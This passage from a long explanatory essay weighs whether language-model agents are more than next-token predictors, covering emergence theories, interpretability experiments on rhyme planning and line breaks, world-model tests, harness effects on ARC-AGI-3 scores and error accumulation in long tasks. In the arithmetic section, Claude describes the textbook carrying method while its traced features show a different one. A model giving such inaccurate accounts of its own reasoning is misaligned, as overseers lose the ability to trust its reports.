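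This explained many of the published jumps, but it didn't show that models never change abruptly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their average penalty in pretraining instead of their size. On certain tasks, a model showed the ability only once its penalty fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring rules. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time as small networks trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

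All-or-nothing scores are also useful. A customer who wants to pay a bill of £12,345 gains nothing from software that gets only four of the five digits right. A jump in such a score can therefore matter a great deal in practice, even if nothing inside the model changed suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues limited their argument to sharp, unpredictable changes in output as models grow. Their argument therefore doesn't count against the claims that a group of agents developed a division of labour or that a network represents the state of a game, because neither claim depends on such a change.

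### A shorter description that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues think the argument over jumps mostly misses the point, because emergence in their sense can be gradual. At minimum, it requires a small set of summary variables that replace a detailed description and still predict what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows using bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, instead of tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once we know them, we need no further detail to make the prediction.

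They reserve the word for systems that also meet at least some of five conditions:

- Scaling: adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly when some quantity, such as temperature, passes a threshold, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation to work more accurately or efficiently.
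- Novel bases: the system discovers a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for representing regularities.
- Generalisation: what the system learns on one task helps it with different ones.

Training makes these conditions harder to judge in a language model than in a crystal. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, without any training. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, since developers adjust every weight using an enormous amount of human text, and impressive behaviour may simply be what the training put in. Such systems can still have emergent properties. Evolution shaped each bird in a flock, but the flock's coordinated movement counts as emergent because a few local rules about spacing and direction produce it. Krakauer and colleagues still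 insist on evidence about the parts as well as the whole.

A jump in a test score doesn't establish emergence. A program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by a study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, which found that sudden drops in a language model's error coincided with the appearance of grammatical structure inside the network.

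They are also cautious about abilities that developers didn't specifically train, such as legal reasoning, because a model may be relying on similar examples in its training text, which outsiders usually can't inspect. They find the claim that networks form internal models of the world more promising, and discuss a network that learned from moves in the board game Othello and seemed to represent the board. In 2025 they judged the evidence for all these claims incomplete.

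One of Krakauer and colleagues' own examples suggests that they ask for too much. They describe everyday psychology as a successful higher-level theory because people predict one another by talking about beliefs and desires, which they did for thousands of years before anyone examined a neuron. If talk of an agent's goals predicted its behaviour equally well, it would be odd to reject such talk until someone had found the goals in the weights. Krakauer and colleagues can reply that a trained system may only be repeating familiar examples, but correct predictions of its behaviour in unfamiliar situations would partly answer that.

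Some parts of an agent are also easy to examine. A harness can record every message, tool request and test result, so researchers can look for a shorter description of the agent's steps even when they don't understand the model's weights.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator is extremely capable, but it can't notice that two problems are alike and adapt the method for one to the other. Intelligence, as they define it, means doing "more with less", using a few general ideas to solve many problems, often by analogy. For example, physicists use the inverse square law for gravity and, with small changes, for electric forces and sound. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models show emergent capability at best, and that their developers have mostly been training them to do "more with more".

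As further evidence, Krakauer and colleagues cite research on people and monkeys learning to associate pairs of symbols. Both can learn a hidden rule by trial and error, which reorganises activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In people, spoken instructions can produce the same reorganisation within minutes. They say nobody has demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

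The comparison is weaker than it looks. A model can also change what it does as soon as it reads a new instruction. Researchers could measure whether the network reorganises internally in a similar way, and the lack of a demonstration isn't evidence that this doesn't happen. Requiring intelligence to be efficient is also partly a choice of definition. A system that solved many kinds of new problems using enormous resources would fail the requirement, though many people would call it intelligent. The reductive claim could be wrong even if agents aren't intelligent, because their capabilities might still need a higher-level explanation.

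### Can a summary contain more information than the details?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a way to measure emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a measure called effective information. Suppose you set a system to a randomly chosen state, let it run for one step and tell a friend only the state it ended up in. Effective information is how much she learns, on average, about the state you chose. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by halving a set of equally likely possibilities.

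Hoel's example has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C with a probability of one-third each. From D, it stays at D. You choose each of the four as the starting state equally often.

If your friend hears "D", she knows you chose D. That reduces four possibilities to one, which is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she hears "A", "B" or "C", she knows only that you didn't choose D. That reduces four possibilities to three, which is worth log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits. She hears "D" a quarter of the time, so the average is

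EI = ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits

The general formula for a system with n states is

EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ (pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the average of that probability over all n starting states. The inner sum is 0.415 for each of A, B and C and 2 for D, so the average over the four states is again 0.81.

If you treat A, B and C as a single state, M, then M always leads to M, and D always leads to D. When you choose each state half the time, your friend can always tell which you chose, so the effective information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The summary scores higher than the full description, and Hoel calls this causal emergence. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) works through the same example and gives the gain as 0.19 bits.

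Hoel compares summaries to error-correcting codes. On a noisy telephone line, a few signals that the listener can't confuse may convey more than many signals that she could mix up. The effect doesn't require randomness, which is relevant to software. In another example, a network of six simple logic gates behaves entirely predictably, but many of its states lead to the same next state. The network's detailed description scores 2.43 bits, and its best summary scores 3 bits.

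However, the two calculations for the four-state system started it in D with different frequencies. The detailed calculation chose D a quarter of the time. The summary chose D half the time and M the other half, which works out at one-sixth each for A, B and C. The difference disappears when both descriptions use the same frequencies:

| How often the system starts in D | Detailed description | Two-state summary |
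|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If both use the same starting frequencies, a summary can at best equal the detailed description, because it only discards distinctions. Hoel acknowledges that choosing a summary "warps" the frequencies. He defends giving equal weight to every state in a description by comparing it to a randomised trial, where researchers assign treatment at random so that the result reflects what the treatment does.

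Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the investigator chooses these weights, which may be unrelated to how often the system is in each state. They also show that maximising effective information can merge states that behave quite differently. Their example is cholesterol, which has two main forms that can affect the heart differently. Raising "total cholesterol" has no definite effect until someone specifies which form is raised, but Hoel's method would still produce a definite answer by averaging over the possibilities with equal weights.

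Their other main objection is that summarising a system and then following it for two steps can give a different result from following it first and then summarising it. The level that "emerges" may therefore depend on how often somebody measures the system. Hoel has since published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025).

The four-state example still shows the kind of compression Krakauer and colleagues ask for. A, B and C behave identically, so merging them leaves two states that predict whether the system will be in D at the next step as well as the original four did. This is true whatever the weights, but the claim that the summary contains more information than the details depends on them.

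Hoel's calculation needs a table with the probability of moving from every state to every other. Nobody can fill in that table for an agent, because a context of 1,000 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 has more than 10^4,500 possible values. An investigator would have to start with a few broad states, such as "test not yet run", "fault found" and "repair made". Eberhardt and Lee's point about cholesterol would then apply, because two contexts that both count as "fault found" may lead the model to do very different things.

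## What interpretability research finds inside the model

"Next-token prediction" accurately describes how pretraining works and what form a model's output takes. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and they examine models as they run to find out whether the phrase also describes the computation that produces the output. Some of their results support the reductive claim, and others count against it.

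### Finding a feature and changing it

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Parts called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other parts process each token separately. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually has many unrelated functions.

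*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, the researchers' employer. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. This network has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labeled features by reading the passages that activated them, then traced which features strengthened which others in producing a particular output.

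The diagram describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers weaken or strengthen the activity in Claude that corresponds to a feature and check whether the output changes as the diagram implies.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed both a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a route through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with California activity from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which the memorised shortcut can't explain.

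An easier method is the probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to read some quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### A rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. One might have expected a next-token predictor to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

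Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the matching word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" features inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers also tried the intervention at each token of the carrot poem, and it worked only at the line break.

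A defender of the reductive claim can say that working out the likely rhyme in advance is simply a good way to predict the middle words of a line, because human poets choose those words with the rhyme in mind. That is a reasonable explanation of why the mechanism exists, but the defender must then accept that the model's choice of "like" depended on a word at least three tokens away, which nobody would guess from the phrase "next-token prediction". Ordinary training failed to produce this kind of looking ahead in the star puzzle, and the rhymes show that training sometimes succeeds. However, Haiku had also been through post-training, and the experiment doesn't show which stage was responsible.

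The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of their prompts, and they mostly describe those successes.

Researchers outside Anthropic have since looked for rhyme planning in other models, with mixed results. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten model sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced activations with ones from another run, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more favourable to the original finding and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's. Models therefore commonly contain information about a future word, but the evidence that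 they use it to write the line is much less consistent.

### Where to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), by another Anthropic team, examines how the same model handles a more mundane task, predicting line breaks. Scott Alexander used this study against the reductive claim. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict where each line ends. Its input tokens don't come with their lengths, so it must learn to count characters.

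In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. That would bring the line to 52, so the right prediction is a line break.

The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using few dimensions. On a straight line, the 150 points would either crowd together or stretch over an enormous range, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

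The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the character count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the likely next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

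Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model. Erasing the six-dimensional count greatly worsened the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Replacing the count of 42 with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. They also created something like an optical illusion by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose. In records of code changes, these characters mark a place where counting may need to start again. Inserting them drew the relevant attention heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect, and those that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs that occur in code.

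A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction, and a defender of the reductive claim can accept all the findings about curves and rotations. But the description of the mechanism gives a reason to expect that "@@" would cause a mistake and most other pairs wouldn't, which "it predicts tokens" does not. This is the sort of checkable gain that sceptics of emergence ask for. The description is still incomplete, because the researchers don't know how the model combines several earlier lines to estimate the width, or how it handles uncertainty about the count. They also recommend choosing tasks that models do very well, because the mechanisms are likely to be cleaner. Messier abilities may therefore not have such neat explanations.

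### Concepts that the model could put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee also worked on. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer stands for the activations at that layer, and h_final for the activations at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J records how a small change at one layer tends to affect the model's output from then on. J is an average over 1,000 prompts, which separates a general tendency to produce "spider" from the effects of one text. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the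 Jacobian lens because a Jacobian is a table of rates of change.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, replacements produced the answer that matched the new word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The rhyme result reappeared in a newer model. After "The soldier marched into the night", replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme again affected an earlier word.

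The part of the activations that the lens picks out never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their variation, and much of what the model does bypasses it. The researchers showed this by returning to character counts. They gave the model a passage with three different tasks, and replaced any count in the forties that the lens could detect with one in the sixties:

| Task | Does the lens show a count? | Result before the replacement | Result after it |
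|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with suitable line breaks | No | Breaks near the right column | Unchanged |
| Give the number of characters in a line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

Results were similar across eleven passages. The model needs the count for all three tasks, but it uses these word-like representations only when it has to report the count or do something further with it. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory, in which the human brain does most of its work unconsciously and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many processes can use.

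The comparison covers what the representations do, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They acknowledge that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops. The lens finds only concepts that match single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Replacing one country with another usually worked, but replacing number words mostly failed, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens misses them.

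There are still few independent checks. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. His team was still revising the report, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

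Part of this study fits the reductive claim fairly well. The lens defines a concept by its effect on words the model might say later, so even reasoning the model doesn't write out is closely connected to its possible output. But "spider" was a step towards the answer "8" rather than a guess at a word the model was about to write, and changing that step changed the answer.

### Good predictions without Newton

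Kepler could predict where planets would go because he knew that their orbits were ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to other problems too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict acquires Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, with the coordinates written as tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

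They then gave the network a little extra training on a related task and watched how it generalised. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up from a few examples. When the researchers showed it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its estimates of the rest were poor. After further training on thousands of other systems, they searched for the formula that best matched its estimates in five separate samples. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

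Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The networks' top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. So reading board positions from an Othello network's activations, as other researchers have done, doesn't show that the network will use the board when it learns something new.

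This is the best evidence here for the critics. As far as these tests show, the networks learned little more than they needed to predict the next token. The evidence also supports Gary Marcus's suspicion that accurate output can hide the lack of a world model.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came partly from how the researchers had presented the data. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, nothing marked neighbouring bins as close together in space, and the network never learned a precise map of them. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

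Liu and colleagues trained networks on simplified versions of the task. They gave the networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to the training inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from mistakes. A network that could use 100 earlier positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Using probes, the researchers could read the measurements of an ellipse from it almost perfectly, so it had apparently learned something like Kepler's method. When they allowed the network only the two most recent positions, they could read the forces almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough for Newton's method but give a network far fewer points for fitting a curve.

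This reply weakens the conclusion that predictors learn only nonsensical rules, but it doesn't show that good prediction leads to the deepest explanation. The ellipse network predicted orbits more accurately than the force network, so rewarding accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. The successful networks also predicted numbers rather than tokens. Liu and colleagues used probes but didn't alter the forces represented inside the network to see whether its predictions changed accordingly, so their evidence is weaker in that respect than the evidence from the rhyme experiments.

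### Addition by narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that together give the answer, rather than a general method like the one schoolchildren learn. It classified individual neurons by the rules they implement, such as making results more likely if they fall within a certain range or if their digits fit a pattern.

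Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another supplied what was in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found no sign of that method in the features they traced.

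This gives critics a good reason not to take a model's account of its own reasoning as evidence of how it works. It also shows that a model can reach a correct answer by an unexpected method. But the rules applied more widely than they seem to. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the publication year of a journal article. The article's volume number ended in 6, and the year before the journal published its first volume ended in 9, so the article's year had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised table of single-digit sums that a model can apply to unlabelled sums in citations is more general than a collection of memorised answers, though less general than an algorithm that works for numbers of any length.

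### Evidence that should change minds

The reductive claim might mean that a model contains only surface associations between words in its training text. That is very hard to maintain for the Dallas question, the rhymes and the line breaks, because when researchers changed an intermediate quantity, the output changed accordingly. If the claim means that everything inside the model is a means of predicting tokens, it is consistent with all these results, but it would have been equally consistent with the opposite results.

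A finding that connected an internal state to an agent's behaviour across many tasks ought to sway these defenders. For example, researchers might find a representation of "the test failed" in the shop agent's model. If switching it to "the test passed" made the agent stop editing, regardless of the programming language or the wording of the result, they could explain and control the repair without discussing tokens. The finding would be more persuasive if other laboratories replicated it in other models. If a network passed the test by Vafa and colleagues after ordinary token training, that would also be strong evidence that prediction can produce knowledge that extends well beyond the training task.

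People who think language models have plans and represent the world should change their minds if such interventions work only on prompts that closely resemble the training text, or if Ma and Rui's usual result proves typical and most models contain the relevant information but don't use it. It would also be a serious problem for their view if a large current model answered physics questions correctly but applied a different law to each new set of planets.

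## What tools and feedback add, and whether errors pile up

Interpretability researchers change something inside a model and observe the effect on its output. Engineers can also keep the model fixed and change the harness around it, which shows how much of an agent's ability comes from the model alone. These harness experiments also help answer an older objection, that small prediction errors must accumulate until any long task fails.

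### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so it rewards learning quickly as well as finishing. People can solve every game, though OpenAI estimates from official play records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

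In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, the foundation behind the games published two sets of scores for it. They appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
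| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than "reasoning effort", a setting for how much private text the model writes before it acts. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run in the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

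Between one action and the next, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol still had a list of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI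 had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra gave a similar result. The published scores compare both changes with neither, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

The model also affects the score. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, which TNW considers the fair comparison between them. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although both the model and the harness differ between those results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites the 99.9 per cent score as evidence that the model "saturates" the test.

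A harness can also give a model too much help. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built to solve these particular games or containing knowledge of their format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, provided the tester reports them. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. It is hard to tell how much of that result is due to Claude without knowing what Nvidia put into the harness.

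Both settings change only what the model receives at each call, so a defender of the reductive claim can accept all this, since "context" is already on the list of things that shape an agent's predictions. But the useful explanation is that the agent kept forgetting what it had worked out. OpenAI's engineers could tell from this what to change, and the same change helped when a newer model replaced the old one. The explanation therefore meets the test for a worthwhile higher-level explanation, at least for these two models, because it still holds when a part is replaced and it identifies what would alter the outcome. Both models come from OpenAI, which trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the explanation may not hold for models that other companies trained differently.

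ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. It wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize recommends treating these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

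### Puzzles that models fail without tools

A dispute from 2025 shows how the same results can support opposite conclusions. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

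Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With seven or eight disks, the reasoning models began to fail, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when they were given the solution procedure and only had to follow it.

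Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, where pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes deliberately stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves and wrote that the pattern continued. When asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models answered correctly, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

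Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles but defended their main result. The models mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, they usually made their first illegal move long before reaching the length limit. With eight disks, this happened around move 40 of 255. Lawsen also accepts in a revised comment that the failures came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much space they have. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

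The most direct test of what tools add comes from three Pfizer employees, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They gave River Crossing puzzles to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without letting it run code. It failed at solvable puzzles, such as getting five pairs across in a boat that holds three people, and in some attempts declared them "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, the same model solved the five-pair puzzle and then one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four.

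The interpreter wasn't enough by itself. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the same training in reasoning, also solved the smaller puzzles by writing a program that searched through the possible crossings. With 20 pairs, there were too many possibilities to search, so both models had to devise a method, and both started with a flawed one. GPT-4o ran its method and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its method, detected the failure, switched to another method and checked it before answering. Khan and colleagues base this comparison on a handful of chat logs, so it shows that these outcomes can happen but not how often they do.

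They conclude that a text-only test handicaps a capable reasoner. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately barred tools to test what the model understands without them. Both sides are right, but about different systems. The model alone can't reliably carry out a long procedure, even with instructions, but with an interpreter it can often write a program that does. Whether o4-mini can solve River Crossing therefore depends on the software around it.

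This counts against the reductive claim as critics usually put it. A program that searches through thousands of crossings predicts no tokens, and it is neither a prompt nor a routing rule. The model wrote the program by predicting tokens, but the solution came from running it. But the combined system's success is poor evidence that the model itself reasons well, because ordinary code did the part the model kept getting wrong.

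### Ten expected errors

The best-known argument that long tasks are hopeless comes from Yann LeCun. In March 2023 he presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that a model writes each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

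P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Even if e is only 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 tokens, we should expect an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a long task to make ten mistakes. The probability that it makes none is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that arguments of this kind assume the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that no mistake can be repaired.

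The formula also treats all tokens as equally important. If the shop agent from earlier had written "I'll run the test" instead of "Let me run the test", the repair would still have worked, but changing one character in the discount calculation could have ruined it. Most real tasks therefore have no single value of e.

Even when both assumptions hold, the formula can support optimism. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to find the longest task that an agent completes with a probability s, if it gets each step right with a probability p:

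H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single questions, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

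Khan and colleagues defended the models in the Apple study with a version of LeCun's formula that counts moves instead of tokens. They calculated that a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk puzzle only about 44 per cent of the time, so failure there needn't mean bad reasoning. This is a fair point about very long solutions, but it doesn't explain the failures on shorter ones. If eight-disk attempts typically go wrong around move 40 and every move is equally risky, roughly half of five-disk attempts, which take 31 moves, should fail too. Claude solved nearly all of those, so the risk per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

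Random choices during sampling don't explain the failures either. Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature of DeepSeek-R1 to zero, so that the software always took the most probable token. The model still failed and did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18 per cent under ordinary sampling. A network can give its highest probability to an illegal move, and removing the randomness then makes it produce that move every time.

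*A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a later paper, gives more support to the idea that errors accumulate. It kept the number of disks at ten and asked for only the first moves of the solution, varying how many. It shuffled the disks' labels so that a model couldn't recite a memorised answer, and the prompt included an explicit rule for choosing the next disk. The decline in accuracy with the number of moves fitted a model of small random errors adding up, which the paper presents as evidence against a collapse of reasoning. Errors may therefore accumulate predictably within one size of puzzle, at a rate that depends on the size.

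### What a checker is worth

LeCun's other assumption, that mistakes are never repaired, is false for most agents. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a test after each step catches 95 per cent of the mistakes. If the agent retries until the test finds no mistake, only about 0.05 per cent of steps end with a mistake.

| Number of steps | Success without a check | Success with the check |
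|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 60% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. These figures assume a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic because an agent that misunderstands a task may repeat its mistake. They also assume the agent can undo a mistake. The shop agent can correct a bad formula after a failed test, but an agent that has sent a customer's money to the wrong account may not be able to recover it.

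*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach much further. Its system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The harness splits the puzzle into single moves and gives each to a separate model call. It collects several answers for each move and accepts one only when it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that show signs of being unreliable.

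The voting rule is powerful if mistakes are independent. Suppose each answer is right 999 times in 1,000 and every wrong answer proposes the same wrong move, which is the worst case. If a move has to lead by three votes, the probability of accepting the wrong one is

1 / (1 + 999³)

or about one in a billion. The chance of getting all of the roughly million moves right is then about 99.9 per cent. Taking the first answer every time would leave practically no chance at all. But if the model reliably prefers an illegal move in certain positions, as DeepSeek-R1 apparently did at zero temperature, more votes will only confirm the mistake.

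The paper acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but uses the puzzle because its difficulty is easy to control. The result refutes the claim that a system built from error-prone predictions must fail at long tasks. It doesn't show that the method works for writing a legal brief or designing a bridge, where nobody can divide the work into a million small questions in advance.

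### When a model reads its own mistakes

Errors also aren't always independent, which can make matters worse than LeCun's formula implies. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

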